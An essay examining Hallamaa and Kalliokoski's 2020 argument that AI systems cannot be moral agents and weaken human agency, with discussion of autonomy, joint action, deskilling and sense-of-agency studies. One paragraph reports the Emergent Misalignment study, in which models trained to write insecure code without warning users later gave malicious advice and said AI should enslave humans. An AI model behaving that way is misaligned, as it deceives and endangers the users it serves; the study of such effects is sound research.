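# Jaana Hallamaa and Taina Kalliokoski on how AI systems challenge the conditions of moral agency

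## The 2020 paper and its account of moral agency

A moral agent is someone who can act rightly or wrongly and whom other people can fairly praise or blame for it. Philosophers have usually reserved the term for human beings. Now that software steers vehicles, detects tumours and chooses what people read, some philosophers have asked whether a machine could also be a moral agent, and others have asked how such machines affect the moral agency of people.

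*How AI Systems Challenge the Conditions of Moral Agency?* (2020) is a short conference paper by Jaana Hallamaa and Taina Kalliokoski, two social ethicists at the University of Helsinki. They argue that AI systems cannot be moral agents and so cannot share responsibility with the people who use them. They also argue that acting in environments run by AI weakens the conditions under which people act and feel responsible for what they do.

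Springer published the paper in *Culture and Computing* (pages 54–64), a volume of the HCI International 2020 conference proceedings. Hallamaa had been professor of social ethics since 2002, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2016), and had worked mainly on theories of social action since 2011. Kalliokoski, one of her doctoral students, was completing a dissertation on what makes a group of people a community. ETAIROS, a Finnish project on ethical AI in the governance of society, funded the work. The project's funder, the Research Council of Finland, lists its aims in *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society (ETAIROS)*, including design processes for ethical AI and evidence-based governance practices.

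Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's 2020 paper is abstract. They start with the basic question of what it takes to act at all, and they report no experiment of their own and propose no procedure. They close by remarking that lists of ethical principles are hard to apply in actual design and use. Hallamaa and colleagues made the same complaint in *Ethics in AI research*, a blog post for the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, where they argued that the published principles are so general that it is hard to tell what carrying them out would take.

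### Tools and persons

People value an artifact for how well it does its job. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called this instrumental goodness, and Hallamaa and Kalliokoski take the idea from his book *The Varieties of Goodness*. In the chapter *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, he uses knives as an example. If a cook wants to carve meat into the smoothest possible slices, the knife that cuts more smoothly is the better knife, and a cook who thinks otherwise is wrong. A knife that cuts badly is poor but not wicked. Von Wright notes that Finnish has two opposites for "good", *huono* and *paha*, and that a tool that serves its purpose badly is *huono*.

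Hallamaa and Kalliokoski follow Immanuel Kant in holding that persons have a different kind of worth from tools and must never be treated merely as a means. Throwing away a useless tool does not wrong it, but discarding a person because someone more efficient is available would violate that person's dignity. The difference between persons and tools also affects who is blamed. When a tool does harm, people look for a human being who is responsible, and Hallamaa and Kalliokoski note that consumer law directs them to the designer or manufacturer. With AI, this search may fail because the cause of a malfunction can be difficult to detect. The result may be a responsibility gap, in which no one can assign moral responsibility for a harm to any specific agent. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski returned to this problem in papers of 2021 and 2022.

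In their 2020 paper, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski worry that standards fit for tools might spread to people. Technical goodness, a further category in von Wright's chapter, helps to explain the worry. It is the goodness of someone who is good *at* something, as a good general is good at commanding. A machine may well be better than a person in this sense. For a Kantian, this implies nothing about the person's dignity, but Hallamaa and Kalliokoski fear that in practice instrumental and technical goodness will displace moral values.

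Hallamaa and Kalliokoski connect dignity to agency by calling agency a basic human good. Kalliokoski explains this idea more fully in the dissertation *Yhteisöllisyyden rajat yhteistoiminnan ja ihmisen perushyvien näkökulmasta* (2020), on the boundaries of communality, drawing on the sociologist Christian Smith's list of six basic goods, which includes bodily survival, knowledge of reality and the exercise of purposive agency. If agency belongs on such a list, a device that served its user well but reduced the user's agency would still harm the user in that respect.

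The step from there to dignity is less convincing. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski write that changes in the conditions of action may change the intrinsic value of human dignity. A Kantian should resist this, since dignity in Kant's sense does not vary with circumstances. Later they write more cautiously that such changes may weaken the basis of people's *sense* of dignity and of the institutions that support it. This claim is easier to defend and is enough for the rest of their argument.

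### Three conditions of agency

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski introduce agency through the example of infants. When a newborn cries, someone comes to check, and when it gurgles or smiles, the caregiver coos back. The baby gradually notices that its actions have effects and learns to control its movements and sounds to bring them about. An agent, then, must be able to change how things are in the world, which they call the ableness condition.

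The baby also has needs, and before long it cries to get something. This is the beginning of what the authors call intentionality. Under the intentionality condition, an activity counts as agency only if it is a means to an end the agent wants. Most ends take a series of acts to reach, and the condition applies to the whole series.

Wanting an end and acting on it are still not enough, because the action might have no bearing on the end. A man who whistles at a locked door in the hope that it will open has a goal and has changed the world slightly, but he fails the rationality condition because he has no workable plan. To meet this condition, an agent must be able to tell realizable plans from fanciful ones and must know at least some of the actions open to it. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski describe this as rationality "in the minimal sense".

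Von Wright had combined much of this in a single definition. In *Good and Action*, a later chapter of the same book, he defines an act as bringing about a change in the world at will, such as unlocking a door. The change corresponds to ableness, and "at will" corresponds to intentionality. Separating the two makes it possible to ask which one something lacks.

The triad comes from Hallamaa's earlier work. In *Yhdessä toimimisen etiikka ja oikeudenmukaisuus*, the philosopher Matti Häyry (2018) summarized her 2017 book on the ethics of cooperation and found the same three dimensions there. In his summary, ableness means being able, more or less, to attain the ends one has set, while in the 2020 paper it means being able to affect reality, whether or not one has any ends. The newer condition is weaker, so many things besides human beings can meet it.

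Häyry's summary also explains why the conditions matter so much to Hallamaa. Rational agents who reflect on their priorities find that their most basic aim is to look after their own agency, since without it they could pursue nothing else. They cannot do this alone, so they need to cooperate, which requires trust.

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski treat agency as a matter of degree. They say that philosophers have not agreed on its necessary or sufficient features, and that in human beings it emerges in stages through physical, social and psychological development. Their claim that AI leaves people with less agency while they remain agents makes sense only on this gradual view. But without a sharp lower limit, the view makes it hard to say what is not an agent. Häyry observed that newborns are hardly intentional, rational or able in any active sense. On his reading, Hallamaa can still count them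 as agents because they give and receive within the network of human relationships, which is a different ground for inclusion from the three conditions.

### From agency to moral agency

These three conditions do not yet concern morality, since a competent burglar satisfies them all. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski introduce morality through Thomas Aquinas's first principle of practical reason, which is to do and pursue good and avoid evil. In *Question 94. Of the Natural Law (Six Articles)* of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas gives this principle the same standing in practical reasoning that the law of non-contradiction has in theoretical reasoning, and he bases all the other precepts of natural law on it.

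The authors ask what someone must be like to follow such a principle, which contains one norm to do certain deeds and pursue certain ends, and another to avoid others. To follow these norms, a person has to discern which deeds and ends are good and which are evil. Discernment alone would leave the person a spectator, so an agent must also be committed to both norms when choosing ends and the means to them.

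Interpreters disagree about how to read Aquinas here. One commentary, *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, rejects the common view that the principle is a command from which more specific commandments are deduced, as "avoid stealing" is deduced from "avoid evil" and "stealing is evil". Hallamaa and Kalliokoski come close to that view when they speak of the principle as a norm that tells the agent what to do. This makes little difference to their argument, because they deduce no commandments and only look for what the principle presupposes. An agent would need discernment and commitment on either reading.

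The demand for commitment is more problematic. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski say that willingness to commit oneself to the principle makes an agent moral. The sensible reading is that a moral agent is *capable* of this commitment and answers to others for failing to make it. They can hardly mean the claim literally, because then a burglar who knows that theft is wrong and does not care would not be a moral agent, and nobody could blame him.

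Aquinas's formula also leaves out the social side of morality, which Hallamaa and Kalliokoski add. People pursue what they take to be their own good without any norm to prompt them. On the authors' account, deeds and ends are morally good or evil because of their effect on other people and their wellbeing. Von Wright held a similar view and considered defining a morally good act as one that benefits at least one being and harms none. He rejected this definition because someone might do good without intending or even noticing it, and calling that act morally good seemed absurd. An account based on effects therefore also needs a condition about the agent's mind, and discernment and commitment can provide it.

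Deeds affect other people, who respond to them. People hold one another responsible through praise and blame, and these practices, together with the effects of their deeds, bind them into a moral community. Such a community exists for some purpose, and its members develop a shared culture and history over time. Kalliokoski's dissertation defines community more exactly, by five conditions: a group, mutual recognition, interaction, a shared ethos and continuity. In the 2020 paper, being morally responsible means acknowledging one's role in the moral community and committing oneself to doing one's share. A responsible person sees herself as a giver and receiver of goods among people who depend on one another, and is willing to look at things from a standpoint that anyone could share.

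Who belongs to the network is less clear than the paper's tone suggests. An infant receives a great deal and gives something back but cannot tell good from evil, so it must be possible to have a place in the network without being a moral agent. Häyry made a related point about animals. They give and receive in the same sense as some human beings do, but Hallamaa's book excludes them from the circle of reciprocity on the ground that its members must be in fundamentally the same position. He wondered whether that was anything more than a preference for our own species, and the 2020 paper contains no answer.

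### The case of the self-driving car

Early in their discussion of agency, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski observe that a self-driving car seems to make decisions and act on them, so one may ask whether to regard it as an agent. They do not apply their own conditions to the car. The application below uses their terms but is not theirs.

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car is approaching a crossing on a wet evening when a cyclist rolls off the kerb. The software classifies the shape as a cyclist, predicts its path, rules out swerving because the tyres would lose grip, and brakes in time.

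The car clearly meets the ableness condition, since it has stopped and the cyclist is unhurt. Intentionality is harder to judge. The car brakes to avoid a collision, but the condition requires an end that the agent wants, and the relevant wants here seem to be those of the passenger, who wants to get home, and the engineers, who wanted a car that does not run people over. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski trace intentionality back to needs, wishes and a rudimentary sense of oneself. If those are essential, the car does not meet the condition. Someone who thinks that a system has a goal whenever it reliably steers toward an outcome under changing circumstances will say that it does.

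The car comes close to meeting the rationality condition, because its software distinguished a manoeuvre it could perform from one it could not, and did so better than a crying baby could. A reading strict enough to exclude the car because its software merely computes its options, without having any idea of them, would probably exclude the baby too, and the baby was the model for the whole account. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski could answer that the baby, unlike the car, is at the start of a development that ends in full agency. That may be true, but none of the three conditions mentions future development.

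So the conditions of agency don't settle whether the car is an agent, but the features of moral agency give clearer grounds for denying that it is a moral one. One of these features is discernment. If the software works by assigning costs to possible outcomes, it puts an injured cyclist and a worn brake pad on the same scale, the first as a very large cost and the second as a small one. The ranking is a good one, and people who cared about cyclists put it there, but nothing in it marks the injury as an evil rather than just a larger cost.

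The car is even less capable of commitment. A software update could reverse its ranking without the car betraying anyone or abandoning a resolution. Nor does the good outcome at the crossing make the car's act morally good. Von Wright objects that a good effect does this only if whoever produced it intended or foresaw it as a good.

The case for the car as a moral agent is weakest on membership in the moral community. If it had hit the cyclist, the family would have wanted an explanation, and perhaps an apology, from the company. Engineers might have corrected the fault or scrapped the car, but nobody would have considered scrapping it a punishment. Although the car logs its journeys, it has no shared history with the people on the road in which it could acknowledge what it did and accept its share of the consequences. Unlike the judgment about its intentionality, this exclusion does not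 depend on how broadly one reads a word like "goal".

The argument depends on a practice, however, and practices change. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski point out that people already name boats and curse at engines. If a later generation began to blame cars in earnest, that would show how people felt about cars, but not whether the cars deserved it. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski need a reason why such blame would be misplaced however common it became. They borrow one from the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who think the obstacle to blaming a machine is the way it gets its goals.

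## Whether an AI system can be a moral agent or share responsibility

Hakli and Mäkelä's *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) is a reply to philosophers who were willing to treat machines as moral agents, or at least to hold them partly responsible for what they do. Those philosophers had serious reasons, and others have offered more since 2020.

### The case for artificial moral agents

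Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate the question of whether something can do good or evil from the question of whether it is responsible for what it does. Most philosophers treat these as one question. Floridi and Sanders count a thing as an agent if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, can also change its state without one, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. They then define morality as a threshold on those features.

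Under Floridi and Sanders's approach, a hospital pump that gives a patient a sedative can count as a moral agent. The pump reacts to the patient's blood pressure, lowers the dose overnight without a prompt, and revises its dosing rules as results come in. With a maximum safe dose as the threshold, the pump is a good agent if it always stays below that dose and an evil one if it ever exceeds it. The approach doesn't require settling whether the pump has a mind, so Floridi and Sanders can also use it to treat animals and organizations as moral agents.

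Floridi and Sanders disagree with Hallamaa and Kalliokoski partly about what "moral agency" means, since only Hallamaa and Kalliokoski include responsibility in it. But if nobody may reproach the pump, it is hard to see what "evil" adds to "dangerous". In von Wright's Finnish terms, the pump looks *huono* (poor) rather than *paha* (evil). The choice of level of abstraction also matters, because a program may seem to its users to rewrite its own rules while its designer knows that a fixed table controls it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this contrast to argue that a program with such a table is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility.

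The French sociologist Bruno Latour attributed action to collectives of people and artifacts. In one example, a car will not start until the driver fastens the seat belt. A driver who wanted to go unbelted fastens it, and nobody could explain why without mentioning the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that artifacts affect what people decide and how they decide it. The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson concluded that if the collective acts, its artifacts carry part of the responsibility too. Giere, in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replied that an object can be causally necessary to an outcome without being responsible for it. A burglar may need a ladder to reach an upstairs window, but people blame only the burglar.

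Corporations are a better model for AI systems than simple tools such as ladders. Economists cannot explain what firms do without ascribing goals to them, and many philosophers think that some firms are themselves responsible for their conduct, in addition to their employees. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that AI systems could be responsible in the same way. The entity must be able to make judgments about right and wrong and respond to them, have the information it needs for those judgments, and control its choices. A firm can meet the first condition through an ethics committee or a compliance department. List sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware should prevent a machine from meeting it, although he thought that the systems of 2021 fell short. He also does not think that responsibility automatically passes to the human designers, since parents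 help to make their children who they are but do not normally answer for what those children do as adults.

List does not treat the convenience of having someone to blame as evidence that AI systems are responsible. A hurricane is not responsible for the great damage it may do, even when no human being is at fault. The weak point in his comparison of AI systems with firms is that a firm weighs reasons through the people who work for it. He replies that it does not matter how a firm comes to respond to reasons, as long as it does.

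Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, use the comparison with groups for the opposite purpose. They argue that it would be unfair to hold a company responsible in its own right, because people set it up to serve their own ends and stay in control of its central values and of what it does. They admit that this argument does not carry over completely to robots, which can eventually act without continuous human control, so they need a separate argument for robots.

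Dane Leigh Gogoshin, also at the University of Helsinki, starts from praise and blame, as Hallamaa and Kalliokoski do, but reaches the opposite conclusion. In an example from Gogoshin (2021), *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents it. Suppose the resentment hurts the man, and next time he turns up. He may have understood why promises matter, or he may only want to avoid being hurt again. His friend cannot tell which, and Gogoshin thinks that blame works either way. It trains people to conform, so the capacity it requires of them is the ability to follow moral norms reliably. On this view, a robot with that ability would be a responsible member of the moral community. Being programmed would not disqualify it, because people also "program" one another through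 approval and disapproval.

Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilt and that people who blame them may be left unsatisfied, and proposes that institutions make amends on a robot's behalf, as they might for people who cannot do so themselves. The larger difficulty is that people change their minds about blame when they learn more about motives. If the friend hears that the man was in hospital on the day of the move, the friend stops resenting him, although he was just as absent. Blame is therefore a response to something behind the behaviour, even if people often guess wrongly about it. Gogoshin is more persuasive on the narrower point that Hallamaa and Kalliokoski require more discernment and commitment of a moral agent than people usually check for in one another.

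### The argument from engineering

Philosophers who deny that machines can be moral agents usually name a capacity that machines lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. Engineers can always answer that they will build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by imagining a robot that already has every such capacity. It is conscious, has emotions and reflects critically on its values. They then ask how it came to have those values.

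To show why this matters, they quote a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things in life matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's without her knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, approves of her new life as sincerely as Ann does. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. His account of autonomy is history-sensitive: since their present states of mind match in every relevant respect, the difference must come from their histories.

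Mele explains the difference through compulsion. A value is practically unsheddable if a person's psychology prevents her from voluntarily bringing about conditions in which she could get rid of it. If she has such a value and did not arrange to have it, the value is compelled and not authentically hers. The argument that Hallamaa and Kalliokoski take over can then run as follows:

1. An agent can be morally responsible only if it is autonomous.
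2. Whether an agent is autonomous depends partly on how it acquired its values.
3. The values that direct an AI system trace back to the people who engineered it.
4. Engineering an agent's values is a form of manipulation that undermines autonomy.
5. Therefore no AI system, however advanced, can be morally responsible.

"Autonomous" here means self-governing. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it runs without an operator, so a vehicle can be autonomous in their sense without choosing any of its own goals. The conclusion about responsibility implies that no AI system is a moral agent only if all moral agents are responsible agents, which Floridi and Sanders deny.

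### Upbringing and learned values

Parents and teachers shape children's values long before the children can object. If being shaped in this way removes responsibility, it seems that nobody is responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that responsibility depends on the kind of influence. They describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he starts to doubt what he is doing, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing left him able to reject the values it had given him. Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot cannot reject the objective its engineers gave it.

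The difference is real, but it does not separate people from machines as neatly as Hakli and Mäkelä need. In the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen points out that human beings have no choice about desiring sugar and salt. Evolution gave them these desires, yet a man who steals a cake is still to blame. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot easily answer that evolution, unlike an engineer, is not an agent, because they say that compulsion need not come from an agent. They might answer instead that the thief can resist his appetite because he has other values, which he can revise. But then a robot with one fixed objective and many revisable values would be in the same position.

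Mele gives Hallamaa and Kalliokoski less support than their argument needs. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) argues that a person is not responsible for an act if manipulators have just replaced values that the person was responsible for having and that would have ruled the act out. A newly built AI system has no earlier values to replace. Mele also imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that scientists keep unconscious for years and then give the complete psychology of a normal adult for a life of one minute. He takes no position on whether a minuteling is responsible for what it decides in that minute.

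Mele's earlier book is more useful to Hakli and Mäkelä. In it he imagines a devil who creates an agent with values it cannot shed, and he counts those values as compelled even though the devil overwrote no earlier values. But he also imagines Athena, who comes into existence with a full set of values and a robust ability to shed any of them. Mele thinks that if such a being is possible, she may hold her values autonomously from the start. Athena differs from the devil's creature because she can shed her values, and an engineer might in principle build an agent like her.

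Gudmunsen strengthens the argument by proposing that an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of it. The causal source is roughly the earlier factor on which the deed most reliably depends. Parents are seldom the causal source of what their grown children do, although a cult that indoctrinates children from birth may be. Engineers often are the source of what their machines do, but they need not be. If a system's dispositions emerged from artificial evolution that nobody steered, no other agent's action would be their source, and the system could be autonomous. The revised argument therefore rules out many AI systems but not all. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) goes further and argues that designed agents can be responsible on all mainstream theories of responsibility.

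Learning raises a different problem, because developers do not write most of a modern system's dispositions by hand. Hakli and Mäkelä anticipated this problem. They argue that a robot that learns may surprise its designers, but it cannot learn without some objective, such as a reward function that scores its behaviour. Engineers supply the objective, the robot cannot discard it, and everything the robot learns derives from it.

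This assumes that the score becomes the robot's own goal, but it may not. Natural selection favoured traits that helped people's ancestors reproduce, yet people use contraception. Training can also produce dispositions nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. When asked about other subjects, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans, although the training examples contained no such statements. No engineer had chosen the attitudes that the models expressed, whereas the dean wanted Beth to have Ann's values.

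Hakli and Mäkelä can reply that manipulation can undermine autonomy even when it fails. If the brainwashers had accidentally turned Beth into a compulsive gambler, her gambling would be no more her own than her hard work was. Likewise, the models did not arrange their training, so its unwanted results are not their own any more than the wanted ones are. This is a good reply, and it is enough to keep these models from counting as responsible. But it relies on their lack of control over their own formation, and children lack that control too. Children, however, gradually become more able to revise the values that others have given them.

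If an AI system could acquire the power to revise the values its makers and training gave it, Hakli and Mäkelä might object that engineers had built that power too. But parents and schools deliberately cultivate the same power in children, and nobody thinks people less independent for it. The argument gives a good reason not to hold a system responsible if it lacks this power, but Hallamaa and Kalliokoski want to exclude every possible system, and the origin of a system's values is not enough to do that.

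### Joint action

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski argue that an AI system can neither be responsible on its own nor share responsibility with the people who work with it. For the second claim, they use a definition of joint action from Hakli and Mäkelä and the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. People act jointly if each of them intentionally does a part and truly believes that together they will achieve a goal each of them has. For example, two neighbours act jointly when they carry a piano upstairs. If they drop it, each is responsible for the damage, even though each held only one end.

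Hallamaa and Kalliokoski argue that AI systems cannot be morally responsible and so cannot meet the conditions of joint responsibility. They conclude that human–AI interaction "is not genuinely or fully collective action".

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski are right that if an AI system cannot be a moral agent, it cannot share responsibility either, because a share of responsibility is still responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä defend the same conditional about robots. Capacities come in degrees, but having some of the capacities of a responsible adult is not enough for partial responsibility. A dog has some of them, and it is not partly to blame when it breaks a vase.

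The conclusion about joint action does not follow. The definition includes intentions, beliefs and ends, but not responsibility. Two four-year-olds who dam a stream together satisfy it, but nobody would hold them fully responsible if the path flooded. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also word the definition as only a sufficient condition, so something could fail to meet it and still take part in joint action.

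They need a further premise, and their paper suggests one. They say the intentionality of an AI system is not authentic, because programmers put it there. If only authentic intentions count, the system does not do its part intentionally and so fails the definition. But this premise would exclude too much. After her brainwashing, Beth could still write an article with Ann. Both would intend to do their parts and want the article finished, which is surely enough for joint action, whether or not Beth is autonomous.

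A better premise is that in full joint action the participants answer to one another for doing their parts. If one neighbour wanders off and leaves the piano on the stairs, the other not only loses his help but also has a complaint and is owed an explanation. On this view the children's dam is an immature kind of joint action, which would explain why Hallamaa and Kalliokoski write "genuinely or fully". An AI system that cannot answer for anything could not be a full participant. But the conclusion about joint action then depends on the earlier argument about responsibility and has the same limits. The premise also leaves open the possibility that a person and a machine might pursue a common end together in some weaker sense.

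Some writers assign responsibilities to machines without meaning moral responsibility, which Hallamaa and Kalliokoski could accept. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats responsibility as a role distributed among the human and artificial agents in a socio-technical system, in which people, rules, organizations and technology work together. Mälardalen University's *Who is responsible when AI goes wrong* explains a functionalist view in which the AI's responsibility consists of carrying out assigned tasks, such as monitoring or checking decisions, and is neither moral nor legal.

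### The appointment queue

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski test their view on software that decides how soon patients see a doctor. Its designers can program it to put urgent cases first. They can also factor in age, social status and signs of vulnerability to make the ranking more sensitive to moral considerations.

Suppose the first version of the software ranks patients only by the symptoms they report, and an old man who lives alone and plays down his pain is repeatedly placed at the back of the queue. The designers add age and vulnerability to the formula, and he gets an appointment sooner. The queue is now fairer, and fairness is a moral quality, but the software has no more concern for him than before. As Hallamaa and Kalliokoski put it, the code that produces the fairer ranking is no different, for the system, from any of its other code. If the new weights push another patient back without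 good reason, she will rightly blame the designers. The improvement makes the software a better tool in von Wright's instrumental sense.

List would agree about this program, because it cannot judge whether its own ranking is right. Gogoshin's answer would depend largely on whether the software could reliably follow the moral norms of its role. If it could, it might count as responsible even though blaming it would serve no purpose. The patient's reaction does not settle this dispute, but it shows that she would gain little from the software being responsible in Gogoshin's sense, because she wants someone to recognize that she was wronged and to put it right.

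The example is an easy one for Hallamaa and Kalliokoski because designers chose the parameters and can explain why. If the software had learned its ranking from ten years of receptionists' decisions, perhaps nobody would have chosen the weight that sends people with a missed appointment to the back of the queue. The designers would still have to answer for using those records and for failing to check the results. But the patient's complaint would be that they were careless, rather than that they wrote an unfair rule, and she might have the same complaint against the hospital for using the software.

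## How AI systems change what people can do, want and know

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's second claim is that working with AI can weaken a person's own agency. They argue this by discussing ableness, intentionality and rationality in turn. For example, suppose a clinic receptionist used to listen to each caller and decide who needed a doctor first, but now software ranks the patients and she reads the order off a screen. The claim is about people in her position.

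### Ableness

Machines first took over heavy and repetitive work, and people could take comfort in still doing the higher tasks. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski think this comfort is fading. In 2020 they mentioned screening programs that find tumours doctors overlook, software that composes popular songs, and translation programs, which they expected to match people's linguistic skills one day. They predicted that people would see their own abilities differently as machines outperformed them in one field after another. People fall ill, grow old and make mistakes, so the easier they are to replace with machines, the more they look like "a source of unnecessary cost".

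None of this affects the ableness condition as the 2020 paper states it. A translator who works more slowly than software can still turn a Finnish letter into English, so she can still change how things are in the world. She may lose the chance to earn a living by translating, and some confidence with it, but that is a loss of ableness only in the stronger sense of Hallamaa's 2017 book, the ability to attain one's ends. The argument depends on this stronger sense, and even then it covers only the losses, because the same software lets the person who receives the letter read it without a translator.

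Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also ask when better machines lead to paternalism, which restricts people for their own good. They leave the question open, but the answer must depend on whom a restriction protects. A ban on human driving would largely protect other road users, so it would not be mainly paternalistic. A care home that takes away a resident's kettle because a robot pours boiling water more safely is paternalistic, since she is the person who might get scalded. If agency is a basic good, as they hold, the robot's safety record is not enough to justify this, because avoiding a few scalds would have to matter more than letting her make her own tea.

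People may also lose skills that they no longer practise, which is a more direct threat to ableness. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI detection software. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers 1,443 of these unassisted examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

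That drop is worrying, but the study was not a randomized experiment, and the season or the mix of patients might explain some of it. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from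 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their rate before AI after adjusting for differences between patients. Some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the result for this group is less certain.

The Polish doctors still used AI with other patients, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. This difference between the studies may matter, because the Norwegians may have looked harder knowing they had no backup. Deskilling is a real possibility where AI is available only some of the time, but the evidence does not show that using AI generally leads to it.

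### Intentionality and rationality

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski write that recommender systems fix or rank the goals available to users without the users knowing it. People may then form false expectations, pursue goals they cannot reach, or waste time and money. For example, a woman might join a dating application because she hopes to marry someone of her own faith. The application shows her the profiles she is most likely to tap, she taps some, and the next batch resembles the last. After a few months she concludes that nobody suitable lives in her city and gives up.

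The woman still meets the intentionality condition, because she taps profiles as a means to an end she wants. The problem is how she came to have her present ends. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski denied that machines have authentic intentions by relying on the idea that a goal is not fully an agent's own if someone else engineered it. Although they do not say so, the same idea casts doubt on whether a user's wants are fully her own when she forms them in response to an engineer's ranking.

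Mele's account suggests that the doubt is usually mild. If a friend explains how the application picks profiles, the woman can return to her earlier hope, so the application has not given her a value she cannot give up. Its influence is closer to advertising than to what the dean's brainwashers did to Beth. But it is harder to resist if she doesn't know about it. A village matchmaker also decided whom a woman would meet, but the woman knew there was one.

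Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's concern about rationality is the quality of the information people receive. Companies such as Google and Facebook use algorithms to direct what reaches people, and even the designers may not understand how the information flows. These systems can favour some sources unfairly and spread disinformation. But the rationality condition was minimal, and here Hallamaa and Kalliokoski ask for more than it required, namely reliable, relevant and wide-ranging information for responsible decisions. A man who buys a useless cure for back pain because sellers' pages displaced the medical ones in his search results may have reasoned well from what he read, and he is still an agent, though a less effective one.

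Bad information can also reduce a person's actual responsibility. If the man gives his daughter the cure and it harms her, his ignorance may excuse him, unless he could easily have asked a doctor.

### The step to dignity

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski fear that these changes will weaken people's sense of dignity and the institutions that support it. Their argument from lost abilities to lost dignity has to assume that people measure human worth by performance, a measure Kantians reject. Still, if people found it consoling that the highest tasks were theirs, many of them must have based some of their self-respect on being better than machines. More capable machines would then hurt them, partly because they were mistaken about what dignity rests on.

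Institutions are more exposed than individuals because their budgets measure performance. A ministry that can get translations more cheaply has a reason to dismiss its translators, whatever it thinks of their dignity. It can still treat them with respect if it gives them fair notice and helps them find other work. If it considered only the saving, it would be treating them like worn-out tools. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's fear that AI will push institutions to treat people this way is reasonable, but they cite no evidence that it is doing so.

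### The sense of agency

The psychological evidence in the 2020 paper is about the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski write that computer-assisted tasks weaken this sense, and they cite a small experiment from 2018. In *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues had 18 adults play a game with Cozmo, a tiny robot on wheels. In each round a balloon on a screen swelled towards a pin, and the player could stop it by tapping a cube. Players lost fewer points the longer they waited to stop the balloon, but lost the most if it burst. In half the rounds Cozmo could also stop the balloon, and if it did, the player lost nothing.

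After each round, the players rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 8. In the rounds where they stopped the balloon themselves, the average rating was 6.47 when they played alone and 6.21 when Cozmo could have acted. The drop is small, and the experiment does not fit the claim it is supposed to support. Cozmo was not assisting anyone, and Ciardo and colleagues contrasted their result with earlier studies in which computers had no such effect.

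Better evidence was available. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a high level of computer assistance lowered people's sense of agency even when it helped them reach their goals, and reports similar results from a study of automated air traffic control.

The robot result has held up. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) ran the game with 30 players in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*. When the robot, Cozmo, was playing, the players' ratings fell from 6.50 to 6.23, although they lost fewer points. When the researchers replaced Cozmo with an old air pump that sometimes broke down before the balloon burst, the ratings barely changed. In a third experiment, a human partner lowered the ratings about as much as the robot did. The researchers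 concluded that people feel less in control beside something they attribute intentions to.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) pooled 146 studies that compared artificial partners with human ones. Nine of the studies measured people's sense of their own agency, which was practically the same with both kinds of partner. So if a nurse feels less in charge when she works with a robot, she might feel the same with a human colleague, and the loss would come from working with a partner rather than from AI in particular. The review did not compare either kind of partner with acting alone.

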